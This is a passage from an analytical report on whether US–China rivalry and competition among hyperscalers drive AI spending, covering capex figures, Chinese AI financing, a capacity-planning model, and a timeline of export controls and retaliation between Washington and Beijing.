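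China also trails the United States in AI spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, estimates China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The report forecasts that capital spending at 13 listed companies will rise 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, similarly estimates that China's leading technology companies will spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. The six largest American hyperscalers are projected to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026).

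Capital spending may understate China's effort. Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, point out that data centres are much cheaper to build in China and that the state directs much of the investment. They cite Beijing's five-year, 2-trillion-yuan plan for computing networks. Adding a fifth of that money each year would raise China's total to only about a quarter of what the six American companies spend, even if none of it overlaps with the Chinese companies' spending.

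Other measures give very different impressions of how close China is:

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI build-out | 15–20% | Rhodium Group |
| Data-centre power capacity, end of 2026 | 43% | Everlyn and colleagues |
| AI compute received since 2022 | 14% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue from AI models (all Chinese models against OpenAI and Anthropic) | 10% | Huxiu |
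| Private AI investment in 2025 | 4% | Stan |

The power figure includes data centres that do ordinary computing, so it probably overstates China's position in AI. Revenue probably understates it, because Chinese developers charge much less than American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that their prices are about a tenth of American prices, in which case a tenth of the American revenue could mean roughly as much paid use.

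China's spending is growing quickly, and its share of the total may be rising too. In 2025 American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, according to a Rhodium estimate in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). Another estimate puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level, which would lower the ratio to between five and seven, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same spending. The Chinese AI company MiniMax earned $79 million in 2025, and by autumn 2026 its annual recurring revenue was about $800 million. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in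 the same quarter.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their ambitions matter even if the government does not share them, since companies are also leading the work in the United States. But the Chinese companies are short of money. DeepSeek's founder, who once said that money was never the problem, now says, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8 percent of the capital spending that Rhodium expects in 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flow. Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, according to Huxiu.

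China's aims remain unclear, because a government that wanted AGI badly but could not get enough chips might also promote cheap models and wide adoption. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to a lack of compute and capital. China's modest spending shows that it is not mounting an effort as large as America's, but it might do so if it could.

Beijing's choices about foreign chips offer some evidence of how soon it expects AGI. In 2025, China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security problems in its chips, which the company denied, and pushed harder for self-sufficiency, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2025). A government that expected a decisive AGI breakthrough within a year or two would have had strong reasons to take every good chip it could get. This suggests that Beijing either does not expect a breakthrough so soon or fears dependence on American technology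 more than it fears delay.

### The case for American alarm

China can threaten the United States with AI even if it is not racing to AGI. Militaries already use AI, and a country with models close to the frontier can use them to find targets, plan attacks and manage supplies. According to Späth, 20 people in tests of the American targeting system matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. If Chinese forces gained a similar advantage and American forces did not, the balance in a war over Taiwan could change even if nobody built AGI.

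A peaceful plan is also limited reassurance. China could redirect its engineers, power plants and data centres from AI adoption to training frontier models much faster than it could develop these resources from nothing. A secret AGI project would not appear in a five-year plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not appear in American budgets. In early 2025 China advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, which suggests that it already considered their knowledge strategically valuable.

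China's position may also improve with time. Goujon and colleagues rate China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, while the United States and its partners dominate chips and cloud computing. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap. If electricity becomes a tighter limit than chips by 2030, as Pilz and colleagues expect, the United States could lose much of its current advantage.

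China's focus on adoption might even be the more effective strategy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open Chinese models attract users around the world, who help improve the models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Americans could come to depend on Chinese AI the way many countries already depend on Chinese manufacturing.

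These arguments give the United States good reason to watch Chinese AI closely and to prepare for its military use. They give less support to the claim that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other. Späth calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post", but he also finds that open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. If that continues, being first will bring only a short lead. Asia Society similarly notes that the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. China's advantage in adoption is uncertain too. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys comparing the two countries contradict one another.

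Those who believe in a decisive lead can answer that past catch-up is weak evidence about AI that improves itself, and that even a small chance of such a lead justifies an American build-up as insurance. The first point is reasonable, because a lead that lasts months today could become permanent if progress sped up enough. The second depends on how China responds. If the build-up makes a Chinese sprint more likely, the added danger counts against it, as does the expense.

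### How the United States looks from China

Chinese officials can read about American ambitions in public documents. In 2024 the commission that later published Luong's paper recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Axios reported in January 2025 that the Biden administration had planned every move to keep China from reaching AGI first. Trump's AI Action Plan describes a race for global dominance, and in September 2026 he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

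American executives have been just as open. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The group would offer authoritarian countries AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies; otherwise, those countries would face militaries strengthened by AI. Americans may have read this as a plan to protect democracy, but China's leaders could reasonably read it as a plan to overthrow them. Their alarm in 2026 over Mythos, which Amodei's company built, is consistent with that reading.

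The American threat is also easier to document than the Chinese one, so a Chinese planner making worst-case assumptions would have to speculate much less than an American one. American companies are spending five to seven times as much as Chinese ones, their leaders say openly that they are building AGI, and the US military has used a commercial model in war.

Chinese observers can misread official plans too. Treating the Trump administration's Action Plan as a blueprint for a national AGI project would be much the same mistake that Americans made with China's 2017 plan. In the Action Plan, dominance mainly means that other countries adopt American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take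 as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

China has put more money into its chip industry after both foreign AI breakthroughs and American chip restrictions. The government's main chip investment fund began with 138.7 billion yuan. It received another 204 billion in 2019, after AlphaGo's victories, and 344 billion in 2024, after ChatGPT's release, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Washington had also temporarily cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips in 2018 and restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. The fund exists to help China make its own chips, so these restrictions explain the timing at least as well as AlphaGo and ChatGPT do.

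Chinese commentators disagree about what American AI spending means. Caixin Global's *How the US AI Boom Echoes the Financial Crisis* (2026) describes American companies borrowing huge sums to defend a shrinking lead over cheap Chinese models. A Chinese blogger quoted in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* worried about how far Chinese companies had fallen behind. He calculated that four American companies had invested 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, while seven Chinese companies had invested only 630 billion. The difference matters for the loop because an official who fears the American lead has reason to spend more, while one who expects an American crash may prefer to wait. Press commentary, however, is only indirect evidence of what China's leaders think.

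## Whether companies spend because they fear rivals

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lasting assets in 2026, about three times as much as in 2024. Most of this spending looks like a response to demand from customers, who take up new computing capacity almost as fast as the companies install it. Rivalry probably adds to the total, most clearly at Meta, but the published figures do not show how much.

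### What the four companies spend

Capex in billions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan in January–February | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 246 | 409 | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

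The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They agree with the companies' own announcements, including Alphabet's first plan for the year, in the transcript of its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Amazon's $128 billion for 2025 is the $139.5 billion it reported in operating cash flow minus the $11.2 billion it reported in free cash flow, the cash left after capex. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2024 and 2025 figures add up calendar quarters.

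Definitions of spending vary a little. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and puts Amazon's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $78.7 billion, while 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites.

### Why a company might build ahead of demand

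Amazon told investors in April 2026 that it typically pays for land, power, buildings and hardware 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, according to *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026). Every cloud company therefore has to build for a forecast, and the right amount depends on which mistake costs more. If a missing unit of capacity costs u in lost profit and an idle unit costs o, profit is highest when the company builds enough to meet demand with probability

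u / (u + o).

Suppose a company expects demand of 100 units, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30. If a shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, the company should build 120 units, which gives it a 75 percent chance of meeting demand. Now suppose a rival would win the customers it turns away and keep them for years, so that a shortage costs six times as much as idle capacity. The company should then build 132 units. In this example, the company would build well above its forecast even without a rival, and the fear of losing customers adds another 10 percent.

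In July 2024 Pichai said that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". *AI Capex Arms Race* treats this remark as the best short case for the boom. Pichai was describing unequal costs like those in the example, but his remark does not show how much of the cost of underinvesting would come from rivals.

A feedback loop also requires that a company lose more from a shortage of capacity as its rivals build. This could happen while the whole industry is short of capacity, because customers whom one company turns away can go elsewhere only once a rival expands. But a rival's new data centres also lower prices and leave fewer customers to win, which can discourage a company from building. In the standard economic model of two identical companies choosing their capacity, where price falls in a straight line as total capacity grows, each company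 builds half a unit less for every extra unit its rival builds.

Companies have more to fear from rivals if one of them is likely to take most of the market. *AI Capex Arms Race* argues that in such a market, slowing down is a bet that the technology matters less than competitors believe, which most boards will not make. This would put the companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma. But according to 鲍, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that there would be six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years and that most businesses would use several. Jassy has an interest in this view, since Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to many developers' models, but the fact that leads in AI have lasted only months so far supports it.

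Scarcity gives companies another reason to hurry. According to Fitzgerald, at the end of September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and owed another $152 billion on leases that had not yet begun and on other obligations. If one company reserves a chip factory's output or a power connection for years, its competitors cannot use it. A company may therefore order early because it expects the others to, even if it is not worried about their models.

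Building too much computing capacity is far more dangerous for some companies than for others. In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that if Anthropic bought enough compute to support $1 trillion of revenue and then earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Alphabet could use its advertising income to cover losses from overbuilding, though perhaps not losses that large.

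### What executives tell investors

When executives explain their spending, they mostly talk about customers. In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the year's capital spending would go toward developing frontier models at Google DeepMind, improving Google's own services and advertising, meeting demand from cloud customers, and investing in Alphabet's smaller businesses. She said the company estimates what each investment would earn and then sets a total it can afford. She did not mention competitors. In April Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was acting on "tangible demand signals".

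Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". He came closer to talking about rivals when he said that Amazon had to invest to keep its leadership. He said it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence on these calls, and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet in October.

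Meta's Mark Zuckerberg speaks more about ambition. In April 2026 he presented Meta's higher capital spending as the cost of bringing "personal superintelligence" to billions of people. He said in September 2025 that an AI bubble was definitely possible, but Meta spent $72 billion that year.

Public statements of this kind are weak evidence about motives. Investors like to hear that customers have already ordered what a company is building, so executives have good reason to talk about orders and little reason to admit to fear. OpenAI's April 2026 letter to its investors did name Anthropic, but only to claim an advantage over it. Board minutes would be better evidence, if they ever became public.

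An executive who does not fear a competitor may still have to spend to reassure shareholders who do. On Alphabet's July call, analysts repeatedly asked Pichai whether Gemini could keep up with other companies' models, according to Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026).

### A loop that needs no fear

The main alternative explanation for the spending is the commercial cycle that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which better models attract users and further investment. For cloud companies, the case for that investment rests on customers' payments and advance orders. In Amazon's version, which Jassy calls a flywheel, companies move their data to Amazon's cloud and then want AI that works with it. The AI uses more ordinary computing and storage, and the revenue from that pays for further investment.

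The growth figures support the commercial explanation. Google Cloud's revenue grew 48 percent year on year in the last quarter of 2025 and 63 and 82 percent in the next two quarters, then doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In that quarter, Amazon's AWS grew 39 percent to $46 billion (Amazon 2026) and Microsoft's Azure grew 48 percent to $33 billion (财联社 2026, *微软，业绩全面超预期*). At these rates, the three businesses' combined annual revenue was about $158 billion higher than a year earlier. Their parent companies' capex in 2025 was $337 billion, and not all of it was for the cloud.

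This weakens an argument that was popular at the start of 2026. *AI Capex Arms Race* estimated that the industry earned $40 billion to $60 billion directly from AI in 2025, compared with AI capex of roughly $300 billion. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand still exceeded supply, but analysts could not yet connect the investment to appreciable returns. Cloud growth has sped up since then, although those figures also include non-AI computing.

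Rivalry can still enter this loop through the customers. Some of the largest buyers of cloud computing are AI developers that compete with each other. According to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, OpenAI had committed $38 billion to AWS and then added $100 billion over eight years, which together would equal about a quarter of the $578 billion in orders that AWS had on its books in October. The newsletter also puts OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft at $250 billion. If OpenAI orders this capacity because it fears Google and Anthropic, Amazon's executives could truthfully say that they were meeting customer demand, even though a race between developers led to some of that demand.

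Cloud companies also finance some of these buyers. Google announced that it would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and provide five gigawatts of its own chips for Anthropic to use. OpenAI expected to lose about $17 billion in 2026, so it pays for some of its computing with investors' money. But the developers also have customers of their own. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $30 billion three months later, which would justify buying more compute even if OpenAI did not exist.

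### Two rounds of increases

The tests of timing, records and excess can be applied to the spending plans the companies announced at the start of 2026 and to the increases they made in July.

The timing of the first round of announcements is little evidence of whether companies were reacting to their rivals. Meta gave its plan in January, Alphabet on 4 February and Amazon soon afterwards. That order followed their earnings dates, and a company cannot rework a $200 billion budget in a few days. Each may still have acted on what it expected from the others, since companies hint at their plans well in advance. Amazon, for example, said in October 2025 that its capex would rise in 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025).

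The size of each increase is more informative. If companies spent mainly out of fear of falling behind, those that were behind should have raised their spending the most. Alphabet planned to roughly double its capex even though it had just released Gemini 3, which had alarmed OpenAI. That fits a company with a successful product and a long queue of customers better than one acting out of fear, although a leader whose advantage lasts only months may be afraid too. Meta also planned to nearly double its spending, but its increase looks more like an effort to catch up, since it did not release its first frontier model until October 2026.

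By July, Alphabet had more reason to worry about rivals. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and analysts doubted that Gemini could keep up. Alphabet raised its spending plan by $15 billion on 22 July, and Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion on 30 July. Budgets that rise a quarter after a rival's success would be consistent with a loop. But Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the 82 percent growth in cloud revenue to demand for AI, and Ashkenazi said that Alphabet still could not get enough supply, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Alphabet had also raised its plan a year earlier, from $75 billion at the start of 2025 to $85 billion in July, when it cited cloud customers, as reported in PYMNTS's *Pichai* (2025). It ended that year at $91 billion.

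Some spending increases are caused by neither customer demand nor fear of rivals. In April 2026 Alphabet added $5 billion to its plan because it had bought Intersect, a developer of data centres and energy supply. Amazon kept its plan at $200 billion that week. Rising prices also push up budgets. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that the company's spending on chips included higher costs for memory and storage, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). The four companies bid against each other for these parts, so their budgets could rise together even if each ignored the others' plans.

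### Spending beyond a company's own needs

Amazon's own forecast is enough to justify its plan. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40 percent growth would raise its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $361 billion. At the current profit margin of 39 percent, that would add some $68 billion a year in operating profit. If Amazon spends $220 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, all on the cloud, the extra profit would be a return of about 13 percent a year before tax, without counting any benefit from keeping rivals out. But Jassy made this forecast while defending the spending. If AWS grew by 25 percent a year instead, the return would be about 8 percent, and the plan would be much harder to explain by demand alone.

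Amazon and Alphabet also have little idle capacity. Jassy says customers use new chips almost as soon as Amazon installs them, and Pichai said in April that Google Cloud would have had higher revenue if it could have met demand. So these companies seem so far to have built less than customers wanted to buy.

How Alphabet allocates its scarce chips does show the influence of competition. Asked in April how he decides who gets them, Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, then plans for Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Alphabet is in effect turning away paying customers to keep its models among the best. This also makes commercial sense because nearly all of its products depend on those models, but a company without strong rivals could train its next model more slowly.

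Of the four companies, Meta seems the most likely to be spending more than it needs for its own business. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, more than half of its $64.6 billion revenue (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Unlike the other three, it has no large cloud business that could sell spare capacity. Meta says that its new AI model, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run and will become profitable only after costs fall. AI already helps Meta sell advertising. According to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, Meta's internal data show that advertisers who adopted its automated tools got 22 percent more for their money. This explains some of the spending, but probably not why it nearly doubled in one year.

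Even at Meta, a large excess would not prove a reaction to rivals. Zuckerberg may want superintelligence for its own sake. The spending would then belong in Richardson's constant g, the term for ambition, and would continue even if Google and OpenAI stood still. A company that hopes to catch up has some of both motives. The best evidence would be whether Meta's budget also stopped growing during a period when its competitors stalled.

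### How strong the reaction would have to be

Even modest reactions to rivals' spending add up across four companies. If each company adds 10 cents to its own budget for every extra dollar that any of the other three spends, an increase that begins for other reasons, such as customer demand, ends up 1.43 times as large. Reactions make up 30 percent of that final increase. The four companies' combined capex is due to rise by about $320 billion between 2025 and 2026, so on this assumption about $96 billion of the rise would come from rivalry. If each added 5 cents, the figure would be $48 billion. If each added more than about 33 cents, spending would grow without limit.

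These reaction strengths are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate statistically. Collier and Hoeffler could compare military spending across as many as 161 countries. A study of AI spending would have four large companies, each with fewer than 20 quarterly reports since ChatGPT appeared. It would also have to account for everything that affects all four at once, including memory prices, the output of chip factories and investor sentiment. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* describes a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which high share prices make investment cheap, and the investment then helps to justify the share prices for as long as people believe in them. That could raise every company's capex at the same time without any of them reacting to another.

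A shared mistake can have the same effect. During the telecoms boom of the 1990s, companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Each had reason to fear being left behind in a market that was not yet as large as they believed. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko traced the 100-day figure to misleading claims by WorldCom, one of the companies laying cable. By 2001 companies were using only 5 percent of the fibre they had installed.

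The most useful evidence would be an event that changed one company's spending without changing its rivals' circumstances. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. This is slight evidence against a strong reaction to rivals' spending, but $5 billion is small compared with the total, and rivals had no reason to think Microsoft had become less ambitious.

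### Cash, debt and shareholders

The loop gain also depends on what restrains spending, and the companies' finances have become much tighter. Alphabet generated $73.3 billion in free cash flow in 2025, but its free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, and the figure for the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion. Meta's fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow.

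The companies have borrowed to cover the difference. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $77.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, and by July it had recently raised $100 billion in debt, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)* (2026). When Meta set out to sell up to $25 billion of bonds in the spring, investors placed orders for $96 billion. Meta also keeps much of the $27 billion in debt for a Louisiana data centre off its own books by financing the project through a separate company, which is 80 percent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl. One analyst expects the four companies' capex through 2028 to exceed the cash their businesses generate by about $600 billion, according to Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026). While lenders are this willing, a shortage of cash does little to limit the companies' spending.

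Companies also deduct part of the cost from their profits in later years. They spread the cost of a server over its working life, which is six years at Alphabet. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and about 65 percent goes on servers and networking equipment, that equipment alone will reduce its profits by around $22 billion a year until the early 2030s, slightly more than its total depreciation in 2025. Profits can therefore look healthy while spending is highest and come under the most pressure a few years later.

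Shareholders have objected more strongly to some companies' spending than to others'. In April 2026 Meta raised its planned capex from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, and its shares fell about 9 percent in after-hours trading. Alphabet also raised its plan that week, and its shares rose. *Same Capex, Different Denominators* attributes the difference to signed orders, since Google Cloud had a backlog of about $460 billion and Meta had nothing comparable. If that is right, investors punish the spending that is hardest to explain by customer demand, which is also the spending most likely to come from rivalry or ambition.

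Meta kept to its plan and raised the bottom of its spending range to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but cannot overrule him. Meta looked for savings elsewhere. It announced about 8,000 job cuts, which Zuckerberg told staff were due to capital spending, and moved money out of its virtual-reality business.

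Share prices fell more widely after the October 2026 results. Alphabet's dropped 12.64 percent on 29 October (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Capex was only part of the reason, because earnings of $2.12 a share were also far below the roughly $3.01 analysts had expected (TechSpot, *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles*, 2026). Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading. Meta's rose more than 5 percent on the evening of its results but were down 3 percent the next morning (Moadel, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, 2026). Microsoft's rose more than 2 percent after it reported higher revenue than expected and capex of $45.2 billion, about $5.5 billion less than analysts had forecast.

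Microsoft has also changed what it buys. About three-quarters of its capex in that quarter went on chips and other short-lived equipment. A year earlier, the share was half. This equipment starts earning money sooner than land and buildings, so Microsoft may be responding to investors who want quicker returns. The change also leaves Microsoft freer to slow its spending later, because it can stop replacing chips more easily than it can abandon a half-built site.

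None of the four companies cut its 2026 plan because of shareholders, and Microsoft's $5 billion reduction came from late deliveries. So far, shortages of equipment and power have limited their spending more than investors have. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" in 2027 and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", while analysts' forecasts for the industry add up to $1.2 trillion. AI shares fell again in November 2026, after the companies had given this guidance. The companies normally revise their guidance when they publish results, so the figures due in early 2027 should give the first clear sign of whether the fall affected their plans. Alphabet would find it hard to stop spending quickly anyway, because it has already committed to purchases worth more than four times its planned 2026 spending.

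## How Washington and Beijing respond to each other

The United States and China react to each other over AI mainly by restricting each other's access to technology, not by matching each other's spending. These restrictions have often followed within days or months of an action by the other side. Most of the two countries' large building programmes have domestic origins, and China spends too little for their budgets to drive each other upwards without limit.

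### The main moves since October 2022

| Date | Move | Stated reason | Did it follow a move by the other side? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | Deny China advanced computing, especially for military use | No single move, but years of Chinese progress | Restricts |
| Oct 2023 | US tightens the controls | Curb China's progress in advanced AI | Yes, Chinese companies were buying chips just inside the limits | Restricts |
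| May 2024 | China puts another 344 billion yuan into its chip fund | Build a domestic chip industry | Partly, but the fund dates from 2014 | Builds |
| Nov 2024 | US-China Commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" | Acquire AGI first | No specific move | Builds (proposal only) |
| Dec 2024 | China bans sales of gallium and germanium to the US | National security | Yes, one day after new US chip controls | Restricts |
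| Jan 2025 | China publishes data-infrastructure guidelines, with about 2 trillion yuan of expected investment | Develop the data economy | No | Builds |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate at the White House | Jobs and American leadership in AI | No | Builds |
| July 2025 | US publishes its AI Action Plan | "Global dominance" in AI | No specific move | Builds |
| Oct 2025 | China extends its controls on rare earths | National security | Yes, ten days after the US widened its trade blacklist | Restricts |
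| Dec 2025 | US decides to allow some H200 chip sales | American jobs, factories and taxpayers | It followed a summit | Relaxes |
| Apr 2026 | China blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | None | Yes, an American company's purchase | Restricts |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg reports a Chinese data-centre plan of nearly $300 billion | None published | Not the sum, but perhaps the preference for Chinese chips | Builds |
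| Sept 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Protect American technology | Yes, the companies' alleged copying | Restricts |
| Sept 2026 | US announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Better communication | Both sides agreed to it | Relaxes |
| Nov 2026 | US restricts the renting of chips abroad | Stop companies getting round existing controls | Yes, Chinese companies were renting them | Restricts |
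| Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Shared guardrails | Both sides took part | Relaxes |

The table leaves out many smaller measures, so the exact counts mean little. Still, six of its seven restrictions followed an action by the other country's government or companies, and none of the building programmes was clearly a response to a particular foreign move.

The quickest retaliation involved minerals. In December 2024 the Biden administration updated its chip controls and added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The next day, China banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In late September 2025 Washington extended the blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and within two weeks Beijing announced controls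 on rare earths that covered advanced chipmaking. Trump threatened new tariffs of 100 percent. At the end of October, once each side had shown that it could seriously harm the other, he and Xi agreed to suspend the blacklist extension and the rare earth controls for a year.

### Building programmes with domestic roots

The 2-trillion-yuan figure for China's data-centre plan predates both Stargate and DeepSeek's R1 by two weeks, although the plan looks like an answer to American spending. Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026 that government agencies were drafting a blueprint for a national network of computing hubs, which state companies such as China Mobile would mostly operate. Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, had already reported an official estimate of 400 billion yuan a year, or about 2 trillion over five years. The estimate accompanied the *Guidelines for National Data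 Infrastructure Construction* (2025), which the NDRC, National Data Administration and MIIT released on 6 January 2025.

The two figures may only partly overlap, although Trivium China treats them as covering the same programme. The guidelines also cover secure networks, data identifiers and systems for checking users' identities, whereas Bloomberg's report is about data centres. According to The Standard, the blueprint was still at an early stage and its details could change.

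The blueprint would require local suppliers to provide at least 80 percent of technology such as AI chips, which would squeeze out Nvidia. This requirement does look like a reaction to Washington, because Beijing would have less reason to insist on it if it could count on buying Nvidia's chips, although it might still want to protect its own chipmakers. The network itself has an economic purpose. Semafor's *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the whole economy will be the main beneficiary, because Beijing wants to use AI to raise productivity across many industries.

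Domestic plans also came first on the American side. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with a target of $500 billion over four years. R1 had come out only the day before, so Stargate cannot have been a response to it. Trump mentioned China as a competitor at the announcement, but the money was private, and OpenAI had wanted far more computing capacity for its own reasons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly offered companies help other than funding. According to Transformer, it called for fewer regulations, faster approval of infrastructure and more government purchases of AI.

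In November 2024, the US-China Commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This proposal comes closest to the race that people usually imagine, but the commission can only advise. The nearest thing to such a programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later and compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up scientific research with AI.

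On spending alone, the loop between the two countries is probably weak, according to a rough calculation. The 13 Chinese companies in Rhodium Group's forecast will spend about $70 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, while the four largest American spenders will add about $320 billion. Even if the entire Chinese increase were a reaction to the American one, China would be adding only 22 cents for every extra American dollar. For the loop gain to reach 1, the threshold for a runaway loop, American companies would have to add more than $4.50 for every extra Chinese dollar, but their executives mostly cite customers when explaining their budgets. The calculation omits American reactions to Chinese models, which could also drive spending.

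### From chip controls to the chip-rental rule

Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the United States used to change them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. The Biden administration came to see them as an underused way to slow China's development of advanced AI. Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in chips and must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal went well beyond parity. In Richardson's model, a race in which each side reacts to the gap can escalate without limit only if at least one side wants more than parity.

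The 2022 rule limited how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s. It made up for some of the lost speed by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. In October 2023 the United States banned the H800 too. Paul Scharre of CNAS, an American think tank, said the aim was to cut China off from leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American businesses (CNAS, 2023).

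Scarcity gave Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips and to get more out of each one. Marina Zhang (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney writes that DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from Huawei and Cambricon. By December, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for a later DeepSeek model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The controls helped create this market for Huawei. Their effect on efficiency is harder to judge, because American developers with plenty of chips have also learned to do more with the same compute.

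Chinese companies also found ways to keep using American technology, such as renting it. The controls covered physical shipments, and the US government did not count cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could legally train its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed, for example, rented out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American authorities also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

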